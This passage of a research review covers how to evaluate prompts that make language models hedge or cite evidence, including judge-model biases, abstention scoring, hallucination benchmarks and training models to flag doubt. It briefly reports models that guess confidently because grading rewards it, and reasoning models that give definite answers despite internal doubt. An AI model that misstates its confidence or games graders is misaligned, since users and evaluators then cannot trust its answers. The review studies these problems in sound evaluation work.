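|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The changes had almost no effect on scores in mathematics and programming. This may be because the judges could check those answers, or because they gave nearly all the mathematical answers close to full marks, which left little variation for style to affect. In a disclosure test, style is therefore more likely to distort scores for clarity or completeness, which are more like the essay scores, than the result of checking an age against a reference, which is more like grading the mathematics.

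These biases can offset one another. In a paired comparison, a grader may penalise a prompted answer for its hedges but favour it for its bullet points. A result of no difference could then mean that the biases cancelled out, so the researcher needs to measure them separately.

### Longer answers and fuller answers

Length is harder to treat as a pure confound, because a longer answer may contain more of what the question asked for. Soumik separated length from completeness with two sets of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, a model had lengthened an answer without adding facts, from an average of 64 words to 178. In another 25, he cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete.

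| Judge | Preference for the longer version when the extra text is padding | Chose the complete answer over the shortened one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five judges could recognize a more complete answer. Three also rewarded padding, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. A disclosure prompt that makes a model repeat "this is my best understanding" in every paragraph could therefore gain points from one judge and lose them with another.

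Soumik also found that a prompt that reduces one bias can worsen another. When he told the judges to reason step by step before choosing, the markdown score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but GPT-4o's preference for padding rose from −0.04 to +0.26. A prompt that combined this reasoning with a rubric and showed each pair in both orders raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on a separate dataset from 58.0% to 69.5%. Claude's preference for markdown didn't fall under this prompt (it was 0.73), so better overall agreement with people doesn't show that a judge has stopped reacting to format.

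In Lin's experiment with Taiwanese examination questions, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher. For each of the six judges, the median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74. Comparing the two families of models that wrote the answers suggests that this correlation does not reflect a strong bias toward length. Answers from GPT-5.6 Luna averaged about 230 characters and those from Claude Sonnet 5 about 520, but their average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. The best and worst sets of answers both came from Luna and were nearly the same length.

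According to Lin, the longer answers to a given question cover more of the criteria. Differences in length between the two families come more from writing style than from coverage, and the judges gave no credit for style.

The comparison between families is weaker evidence than it looks, because the families may also differ in quality. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and the judges rewarded length, the two effects could cancel and produce equal averages. Soumik's padded pairs avoid this problem by varying length while keeping the facts the same. However, his judges had no reference answer and Lin's usually did, which may also have made length matter less to Lin's judges.

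### When length affects both confidence and correctness

Length can also distort the evaluation of confidence scores. The probability of a whole answer is usually calculated as the product of its token probabilities, which are all below 1, so longer answers get lower scores. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Kim and Kang avoided this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

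Some automatic grading methods also penalize length. ROUGE-L, for example, scores an answer from 0 to 1 by the words it shares, in order, with a reference answer, and researchers often count an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.5. If the reference is "20", the answer "20" scores 1. "Ken Noda was 20" scores only 0.4, because three of its four words aren't in the reference, so it counts as wrong. Adding a hedge, as in "I'm not certain, but I think Ken Noda was 20", lowers the score to below 0.2.

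If a researcher combines the two methods, long correct answers get a low confidence score and are marked wrong. The confidence score then appears to have detected an error, which raises its AUROC. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proved that this kind of shared bias distorts AUROC in general. Grading errors that are unrelated to the confidence score pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method, while errors that are related to it make some methods look better or worse than they are.

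They then compared eight ways of estimating uncertainty, using seven ways of grading correctness, with four models and four datasets. As a check, they also used answer length alone as a measure of uncertainty. Length did about as well as some of the real methods when they graded by word overlap, but it came last when a judge model graded the answers.

Judge models had the least length bias of the grading methods tested. The correlation between answer length and the judge's verdict was about 0, compared with −0.5 to −0.7 for the versions of ROUGE that penalize extra words. On 450 answers, the judge's kappa with four human annotators ranged from 0.80 to 0.85, close to the annotators' agreement with one another. For ROUGE-L with the usual 0.5 cut-off, kappa was 0. These results are compatible with Soumik's findings about padding, because this judge compared short answers with a reference, while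 Soumik's judges chose the better of two longer answers.

Santilli and colleagues warn that style could cause the same problem when a judge model grades answers that express their uncertainty in words. They don't test this, but EMBER's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and hedges half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. The hedges carry no information, so their true AUROC is 0.5. With GPT-4o's error rates on GPT-4's answers, the verdicts would be:

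| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 31.4 | 18.6 |
| Hedge | 24.4 | 25.6 |

Hedges appear in 58% of the answers the judge rejects and 44% of those it accepts, so using hedges to predict rejection gives an AUROC of 0.57. The judge's bias against hedges would make hedges that are unrelated to correctness look like signs of error. A disclosure prompt could then seem to reduce accuracy and help readers find errors even if it did neither.

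### Grading the claim without its hedges and labels

Researchers can keep hedges and labels from affecting correctness grades by removing them before grading. "I'm not certain, but I think Ken Noda was 20 [from memory]" becomes "Ken Noda was 20", which the judge compares with the reference answer. Researchers can have another model make these edits, and should edit the baseline answers the same way. They can score the hedges and labels in a separate step, using the original text.

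The EMBER experiment gives a rough idea of how much removing hedges could help, because its hedged answers are edited copies of plainer ones. Removing the hedges perfectly would restore the originals and bring the share of GPT-4's correct answers that GPT-4o accepts from 73.7% back to 92.7%.

A hedge can't always be removed without changing the claim. "He was 19 or 20" expresses doubt but has no separate hedge to delete. "I don't know, maybe 20" becomes "20" and earns full credit for what may have been a refusal to answer. Cutting "possibly only in adults" from "The drug works, possibly only in adults" removes a restriction along with the hedge and leaves a much broader claim. A model that edits answers may also correct mistakes. People should therefore compare a sample of answers before and after editing, without knowing which prompt produced them.

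Warning the judge is simpler but less effective. EMBER tested one prompt that told judges expressions of certainty or doubt might be deceptive, and another that asked for reasoning before the verdict. Both made the judges more robust, but neither removed the effect. In Jadhav and colleagues' study, instructions to ignore style failed for essays.

### Pairs that differ only in wording

A researcher can also measure how the wording affects the judge's grades instead of removing it. This involves taking a sample of baseline answers, adding the hedges and labels that the disclosure prompt tends to produce, and having the judge grade both versions one at a time. If the judge marks 90% of the right answers as correct in their original form and 80% with the additions, the ten-point difference is the effect of the wording. The researcher can then use the judge's error rates on the two versions to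 correct the reported accuracy of the baseline and disclosure-prompt answers.

The main danger, as Datta and Baitalik's pilot illustrates, is that if the additions sound unnatural, the pairs will measure the judge's reaction to bad writing. EMBER checked its edited answers by hand and had to revise about 2% of the factual ones.

A model may hedge mostly on hard questions, where the judge's verdict is less certain and a hedge could more easily change it. Adding hedges to a random sample of answers would then underestimate how much hedging distorts the grades. To avoid this, the researcher can also make pairs by removing hedges from real prompted answers.

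### Adjusting for length

Length allows a statistical correction. The researcher fits a regression to the scores of all the answers:

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{prompted}_i + \gamma\,\text{length}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\text{prompted}_i$ is 1 for a prompted answer and 0 for a baseline answer, $\gamma$ is the change in score associated with each extra word, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the other terms don't explain. $\beta$ is the estimated effect of the prompt when comparing answers of equal length. Length-controlled win rates (Dubois et al., 2024) make a similar correction to paired comparisons.

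The regression can't distinguish padding from content. Suppose baseline answers average 60 words and score 6.0 for completeness, while prompted answers average 100 words and score 6.4. If scores within each set rise by 0.1 points for every ten extra words, the 40 extra words account for the entire gain and $\beta$ is 0. That is the right result if the judge was rewarding padding. But the data would look the same if the prompt had led the model to add 40 words of relevant facts, and the adjustment would then remove a real improvement.

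In Lin's results, length and score correlate strongly for a given question, probably because longer answers are more complete, so a length adjustment based on that correlation would penalize the more complete answers.

Pairs like Soumik's, in which the extra words add no facts, give a better estimate of $\gamma$. If 40 words of padding raise a score by 0.1, the researcher should subtract only 0.1 from the 0.4 gain. The researcher needs new padded pairs for each judge, since one judge may reward padding and another penalize it. The correctness score needs less adjustment if the judge compares only the relevant claim with the reference.

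### Random labels on baseline answers

Evidence labels may impress a judge whether or not they are accurate. To measure this effect, the researcher should take labels from the prompted answers and attach them at random to claims in the baseline answers. Both sets then have the same mix of labels and about the same number per answer, but the labels in the baseline answers are unrelated to the claims they are attached to.

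Suppose a judge scores overall quality out of 10 and gives these averages (the numbers are made up):

| Answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.0 |
| Baseline with random labels | 6.8 |
| Prompted | 7.1 |

Adding random labels raises the grade by 0.8 points without improving the answers, so the presence of labels alone could account for 0.8 of the 1.1 points that the prompt seems to add. Better answers, more accurate labels, and anything else the prompt changed, such as hedges and length, together account for at most 0.3 points.

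The control is imperfect because some random labels will be accurate by chance, especially if most of the labels are the same. Others will be false, such as "[source linked]" where there is no link, and the judge may lower the score for them. In that case, 6.8 understates how much labels alone raise the score, and the prompt improved the answers themselves by less than 0.3 points. If the rubric gives points for labels, the control mostly measures the circularity described in the previous section, so it works best with criteria that labels shouldn't affect, such as correctness.

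Two more versions of the prompted answers can help explain the remaining 0.3. In one, the researcher removes the labels. In the other, the researcher keeps them but shuffles them among the claims:

| Prompted answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labels removed | 6.1 |
| Labels shuffled | 6.9 |
| Labels as written | 7.1 |

Without labels, the prompted answers score 0.1 above the baseline because of changes to the rest of the text. Shuffled labels add 0.8, the same amount that random labels added to the baseline. Putting the labels back on the right claims adds the final 0.2, the only part of the gain that depends on which label each claim gets. Real results may not add up so neatly, because a judge could react differently to labels on better answers.

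Detecting differences this small takes many questions. If the score difference between a prompted answer and the baseline answer with random labels has a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, the 95% interval for the remaining 0.3-point difference is about −0.1 to 0.7 with 100 questions and about 0.1 to 0.5 with 500.

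## Accounting for questions the model declines

A disclosure prompt may lead a model to write "I don't know" where it would otherwise have guessed. Such abstentions can make the remaining answers look more accurate simply because the model has skipped the hard questions. Suppose a model faces the same 100 questions with and without a disclosure prompt (the numbers are made up):

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions |
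|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 70% |
| Prompted | 60 | 15 | 25 | 75% | 80% |

Accuracy on answered questions, or selective accuracy, rises by ten points, while the number of right answers falls by ten. Reporting only the 80% selective accuracy makes it look as if the prompt improved the model's knowledge. Counting every declined question as wrong gives the prompted model 60% and hides that it made half as many errors as without the prompt. The researcher should report the numbers of right, wrong, and declined answers.

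Declining questions at random would have left accuracy at about 70%, so the prompted model chose which questions to decline better than chance. But the researcher might have achieved the same accuracy without the prompt by keeping only the 75 baseline answers with the highest token probability. If 80% of those are also right, the prompt was no better than token probability at picking out doubtful questions. This compares the two methods at the same coverage on a risk-coverage curve.

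Other scores can also rise when coverage falls. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, asked models separately whether they could verify a claim and whether they could refute it. The method abstained when the two replies conflicted or the model could do neither. It raised macro F1 by about six percentage points over a single check but lowered coverage.

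### The penalty for a wrong answer

To decide whether 15 fewer errors are worth ten fewer right answers, the researcher has to say how bad an error is. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a declined question 0, and a wrong answer −L. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the researcher sets $t = L/(1+L)$ and solves for the penalty:

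$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Thresholds $t$ of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9, respectively. Models rank in the same order if declining earns $t$ points and a wrong answer earns nothing.

In the example, the baseline scores $70 - 30L$ and the prompted model $60 - 15L$:

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Baseline | Prompted | Decline everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2/3 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
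| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | −75 | 0 |

The prompted model scores higher than the baseline when the penalty exceeds 2/3, which means a threshold above 0.4. If the prompt changed only which questions the model answered, the baseline got 10 of the 25 declined questions right and 15 wrong, an accuracy of 40%. Declining them therefore helps only someone who wants answers to be more than 40% likely to be right. At a penalty of 9, both versions score lower than a model that never answers.

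No single penalty suits every use, because a wrong drug dose may do far more harm than a wrong age for a pianist. The researcher should specify the main penalty in the plan, along with the main outcome, and report results under a few other penalties as well.

### The forced-answer check

The totals alone can't show whether the prompt changed only which questions the model answered. The same 60 right and 15 wrong answers could arise if the prompt led the model to correct five errors but also to decline 25 other questions, 15 of which it would have got right and 10 wrong.

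To tell these cases apart, the researcher makes the model answer the 25 questions it declined. If it gets 10 right, its total is 70, the same as the baseline, so the prompt has not changed how many questions the model can answer correctly. If it gets 15 right, its total is 75, and the prompt may have improved the answers themselves. The check is rough with only 25 questions, because 10 right answers are compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 60%. For multiple-choice questions, the researcher must also allow for luck, since random guessing among four options would get about six of the 25 right. Any questions the baseline declines need the same check.

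Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran a similar check on two OpenAI models. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction that wrong answers carried no penalty, so the model should make its best guess:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
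|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini has higher ordinary accuracy than GPT-5-mini when the models can decline questions, but GPT-5-mini moves slightly ahead when both have to guess. Assuming its other answers stayed much the same, GPT-5-mini was right on only about 9% of its extra attempts, compared with 43% of the questions it answered when it could decline, so it had mostly declined questions it couldn't answer.

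### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The 2026 article develops an argument from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They argue that training on large amounts of text leaves a model able to produce plausible statements about facts that rarely appear in that text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model at this stage to invent at least about a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

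Later training should teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests discourage it. When a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose models and training methods, so they tend to select models that guess. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to score answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

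Asking a model not to guess may not be enough. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, and doing so in the main benchmarks, where developers will notice it, instead of adding more specialised tests of hallucination. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. The researcher can check this by raising the stated confidence threshold and seeing whether the model declines more often.

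In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on four models. As a simple way to reduce errors, they had each model answer a SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Their published scores imply these percentages when the prompt didn't mention the scoring, give or take a point for rounding:

| Model | Right / wrong / declined, without the check | Right / wrong / declined, with the check | Check pays above a threshold of about |
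|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 | 0.2 |

As in the made-up example, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones for all four models, but accuracy fell. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check.

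Stating the scoring rule in the prompt helped even without the check. With a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22, while the other two models gained less. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the check improves the score at every penalty, including zero, once the prompt states the rule. The result at zero is harder to interpret because they replaced the check there with a procedure that picks the better of the two answers and never abstains. That procedure might have raised ordinary accuracy as well.

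### How much the incentive explains

*OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentary in The Algorithmic Bridge, points out that the idea is old. Kalai and colleagues accept this, citing work on error penalties from 1970 and school exams that deduct marks for wrong answers. They say the new parts are stating the penalty to the model and changing the main benchmarks.

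*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about guessing but also lists other causes of overconfidence. One is training on human ratings, which can reward confident answers whether or not they are right. New scoring rules for benchmarks wouldn't remove that cause unless developers also changed the ratings.

The mathematics shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not that benchmarks are the reason real models guess. Developers can evidently resist the incentive to guess, at least in part, which is evidence against a strong version of that claim. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined 63% of SimpleQA questions and so scored below an older model on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the same questions without any instruction to do so.

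Kalai and colleagues also concede that a test with a stated threshold is less like ordinary use, because real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. They acknowledge too that sorting responses into right, wrong and declined leaves no category for "I would guess", which is the kind of response many disclosure prompts are meant to produce.

### AA-Omniscience and net scores

Some newer tests do penalize errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, present 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A judge model sorts the responses into $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ declined. The main score and the hallucination rate are

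$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index uses a penalty of 1, so it rewards answering when confidence is above 50%. In the made-up example, it would rise from 40 to 45. The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. The baseline in the example gets 70% of its answers right but has a hallucination rate of 100% because it never declines.

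At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. Live in the Future, a website, reports a later result for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Figures marked "about" follow from the published ones:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | about 31% | 4.8 |
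| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | nearly 90% | about 38% | about 19 |

GPT-5.5 has the highest hallucination rate in the table and by far the highest index. It rarely declined questions it couldn't answer correctly, but it answered many more questions correctly than the other models. Claude 4.5 Haiku made the fewest errors but still had an index below zero because its wrong answers outnumbered its right ones.

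A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth at launch. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, which would lower the threshold to one third. Partially correct answers also score 0, so a model loses a point if a prompt makes it round a correct 24.8 to 25, but gains one if a prompt makes it replace a wrong figure with a vague, acceptable one.

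Every model in this test is told to say when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The results therefore describe models under a kind of disclosure prompt, with no baseline without one. Artificial Analysis has released 600 of the questions, so a researcher could run them with and without the instruction.

Developers have begun to use the same arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and performance report that accompanies the model. The card uses a "net score" that gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. A net score still needs the counts of correct, incorrect and declined answers beside it, because very different models can get the same score. On 100 questions, a model could score 40 by getting 70 right and 30 wrong, or by getting 40 right and declining the other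 60.

### AbstentionBench

A model may also need to decline because the question has no good answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about a dog's dose of a drug prescribed by weight. A forced-answer check makes no sense for these questions, because they have no correct answer.

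The main score is recall, the share of questions the model should decline that it does decline. A model that declined everything would have perfect recall, so the benchmark also includes answerable questions and measures precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall because precision was generally high. Precision may be lower under a disclosure prompt, so a researcher testing such a prompt with this benchmark should report both scores.

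Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so.

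Kirichenko and colleagues tested a model at successive stages of its training and found that the last stage, which rewards answers a program can verify as correct, made it abstain less often. This result bears on the argument about incentives more directly than a survey of benchmarks does, although it comes from one family of models and concerns rewards in training, not leaderboards. All the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores may not describe current models.

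### Heavily hedged answers that still name an answer

All of these scores depend on what counts as declining. The judge's instructions in AA-Omniscience include a worked example about who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The example response is an admission of not knowing, followed by a guess that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the judge must mark the question as not attempted because of the admission. AbstentionBench has a broader definition that includes communicating uncertainty or caveats and giving partial answers. Under that definition, "I'm not certain, but I think Ken Noda was 20" might count as abstention, and a disclosure prompt could raise recall just by adding hedges. The benchmark's judge model agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample, so it may also classify borderline cases either way.

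For a disclosure test, a sensible rule is to count a response as an answer if it gives one specific answer, however heavily hedged. The hedge then affects the confidence score. A response that gives no answer, or lists several candidates without preferring one, counts as declined. "I don't know, maybe 20" doesn't clearly fit either category, so the researcher should record such responses separately and calculate the results twice, once counting them as answers and once as declined.

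The choice can matter. Suppose 10 of the 25 declined questions in the example have responses of this kind, and four of the ten guesses are right:

| Treatment of the ten guesses | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All count as declined | 60 | 15 | 25 | 80% |
| All count as answers | 64 | 21 | 15 | 75% |
| Right ones count as answers, wrong ones as declined | 64 | 15 | 21 | 81% |

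The last treatment is an error because it credits lucky guesses without penalizing unlucky ones. A judge can make this error if it sees the reference answer while deciding whether the model attempted the question. The researcher can prevent this by having the judge first classify the response without the reference, then grade its correctness in a separate request.

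## What experiments have found about disclosure and accuracy

Few experiments on disclosure prompts treat accuracy as the main outcome. Researchers mostly test whether a prompt makes a model's wording match its confidence, and they report accuracy to check that the prompt did no harm. Researchers who train models to flag their doubts report larger gains in accuracy, but some of those gains come from changes in how the model formats its answers or which claims it makes.

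### Four one-sentence prompts

The largest test of prompting is *MetaFaith*. Liu and colleagues gave 16 models 1,000 questions from each of ten sets, which covered trivia, science, mathematics, common sense and detecting invented facts. Each model answered with no disclosure prompt and with each of four one-sentence prompts. They measured faithfulness with cMFG, the score that gives equal weight to every level of consistency.

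With no prompt, the models stated nearly everything as fact, even when their answers changed between attempts. Their average cMFG scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, with an average of 0.45 across all 16 models. Each of the four prompts raised that overall average to between 0.51 and 0.53, so the choice of wording mattered little overall. The largest gain was 0.20, for OLMo 2 7B, a small open model.

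These averages hide large effects in both directions. On a set of exam questions, Tulu 3 8B's cMFG fell from 0.27 to 0.13 when the model was told to hedge precisely, but rose from 0.27 to 0.46 when it was asked to rely on its own perception. A researcher who tried only one of these wordings could have concluded either that such instructions help or that they hurt.

Hedging every answer equally can score up to 0.75, so these gains don't prove that the models hedged in the right places. Liu and colleagues correlated average decisiveness with average consistency across question sets. The correlation was statistically significant for only two of the 16 models, and the median was roughly 0.1. So most models didn't reliably hedge more on the sets where their answers were less consistent, although these averages can't rule out that they hedged more on the less consistent answers within a set.

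### Twelve longer prompts

Liu and colleagues then added longer instructions to one of the simple prompts and tested them on five models and three sets of factual questions. In one instruction, they compared the model to a light bulb that dims when it is unsure. In another, they promised the model a reward for wording that matched its confidence, and in a third, they told it that it had recently made a serious mistake through overconfidence.

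No instruction raised a model's average cMFG by more than 0.08. The most dependable was a set of four worked examples with written-out reasoning, which raised it by 0.02 to 0.08. To make them, the researchers picked questions that each model answered consistently and others that it didn't, then rewrote its answers by hand with suitable hedges. Telling the model to be shy lowered the score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini but raised it for Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers tried five to ten wordings of most instructions and reported the best, which probably makes the gains look slightly larger than they are.

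Liu and colleagues also tested Fact-and-Reflection, an existing prompting method in which a model sets out relevant facts and reflects on them before giving its confidence. It scored 0.17 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for the simple prompt alone. They conclude that methods for matching confidence to correctness can harm faithfulness.

The change in score may have little to do with the wording of the answers. A second method in the comparison, which estimates uncertainty without rewriting the answer, scored even lower, at 0.10 to 0.17. That would make sense if the researchers calculated cMFG using each method's own confidence estimate instead of consistency. The low scores would then mean that the two measures of confidence disagree, not that the answers became less faithful.

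### Telling a model that it knows how sure it is

The prompts in *MetaFaith* draw on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 20 versions of a prompt that describes the model as having "high metacognitive sensitivity", the ability to judge its own confidence accurately. The prompts also list phrases with probabilities from a survey, such as "almost certain" for 92% and "about even" for 51%.

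Liu and colleagues added these prompts to the simple one and tested 14 models on all ten question sets. Average cMFG rose from 0.52 to 0.66, and every model improved. The effect on accuracy varied, as these six models illustrate:

| Model | cMFG, simple prompt | cMFG, metacognitive prompt | Accuracy, simple prompt | Accuracy, metacognitive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 35% | 43% |
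| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.60 | 0.69 | 49% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.53 | 0.65 | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.51 | 0.64 | 45% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 48% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 36% | 32% |

Across the 14 models, accuracy rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points. It went up in nine, down in four and stayed the same in one, with changes ranging from −4 to +8 points. With about 10,000 questions per model, the larger changes are unlikely to be random variation. But there was no control prompt of the same length, so the metacognitive content may not have caused them.

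The grading rule may also have favoured some hedged answers. The judge model had to mark an answer correct if it contained text equivalent to any accepted answer, so an answer that named two candidates could earn full credit. The limit of 250 tokens per response could have had the opposite effect by cutting off longer answers. Declined questions are a smaller concern because models declined at most 5% of questions in the main tests.

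The results suggest that more faithful hedging did not reduce these models' accuracy on average. They are weaker evidence on whether asking for hedges reduces errors, because the experiment compared two disclosure prompts. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

Some of the gain in faithfulness may come from how it was measured. Gemini's gain would be 0.06 instead of 0.12 without the hallucination-detection set, where its cMFG rose from 0.00 to 0.68. The zero probably reflects empty consistency bins. The prompts also give models phrases that the judge's instructions rank by firmness, with "almost certain" above "very good chance", so the judge may score these phrases more accurately than hedges the models choose themselves.

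A further test on trivia questions separated the list of phrases from the statement about self-knowledge. Where the table gives a range, prompts written by GPT-4o and by Claude had slightly different averages:

| Model | Simple prompt | List of phrases added | Self-knowledge added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
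| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

The statement about self-knowledge works without the list, so the shared phrases can't explain the whole effect. But no score exceeds the 0.75 that a model can reach by hedging uniformly, and a similar statement made hedges less informative in all four models Liu and Cohan tested.

Three graduate students in language technology compared 120 pairs of answer sets, each pair with three answers written under the simple prompt and three under a metacognitive one. They judged which set conveyed uncertainty better. They chose the metacognitive set in 83% of the comparisons and agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). Because they were told not to let correctness affect their choice, the result doesn't measure accuracy. It also doesn't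 compare either prompt with a baseline answer.

### Training a model to flag its doubts

A prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has, whereas training can reward the model for flagging wrong answers and leaving correct ones unflagged. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to insert an uncertainty marker into its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A correct answer earned 5 points without a marker and 3.5 with one, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without a marker and earned 0 with one.

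Average accuracy on six question sets rose from 17.67% to 28.53%. Over the same period, the share of responses with a final answer line rose from 58.90% to 99.93%. The grader took the answer from that line, so a response without one presumably counted as wrong. Dividing accuracy by the share of completed responses gives the accuracy on completed answers:

| Question set | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Completed before training | Accuracy on completed answers before training |
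|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.6% | 40.8% | 77.0% | 28.1% |
| TriviaQA | 36.2% | 56.0% | 72.0% | 50.3% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 12.4% | 25.6% | 51.4% | 24.1% |
| HotpotQA | 22.0% | 27.8% | 62.8% | 35.0% |
| MuSiQue | 4.2% | 6.6% | 50.8% | 8.3% |
| Average of all six sets | 17.67% | 28.53% | 58.90% | 30.0% |

On average, completed answers were no more accurate after training (28.5%) than before (30.0%), so better formatting could account for the entire gain. This assumes that the questions left unfinished were of ordinary difficulty. If they were harder, some of the gain is real. For completion to explain the whole gain, the untrained model would have needed to get 26% of the unfinished questions right. If it could have got only 15% right, training would have added about five points beyond the effect of completion.

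The results differ by question set. On Natural Questions, the untrained model got only 28% of its finished questions right. It would have needed to get 83% of the unfinished ones right to match the trained model, so training must have improved the answers themselves. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, the untrained model would have needed only 16%, so the gain could easily come from the trained model finishing more questions. The clearest gains are on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the two sets that mainly test recall of facts, perhaps because the training questions resembled TriviaQA.

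More frequent flagging didn't raise accuracy either. On a separate set of 1,100 questions, an earlier version of the reward produced markers in 40.0% of responses, with 48.7% accuracy. The final version produced markers in 57.5% of responses, with 46.6% accuracy.

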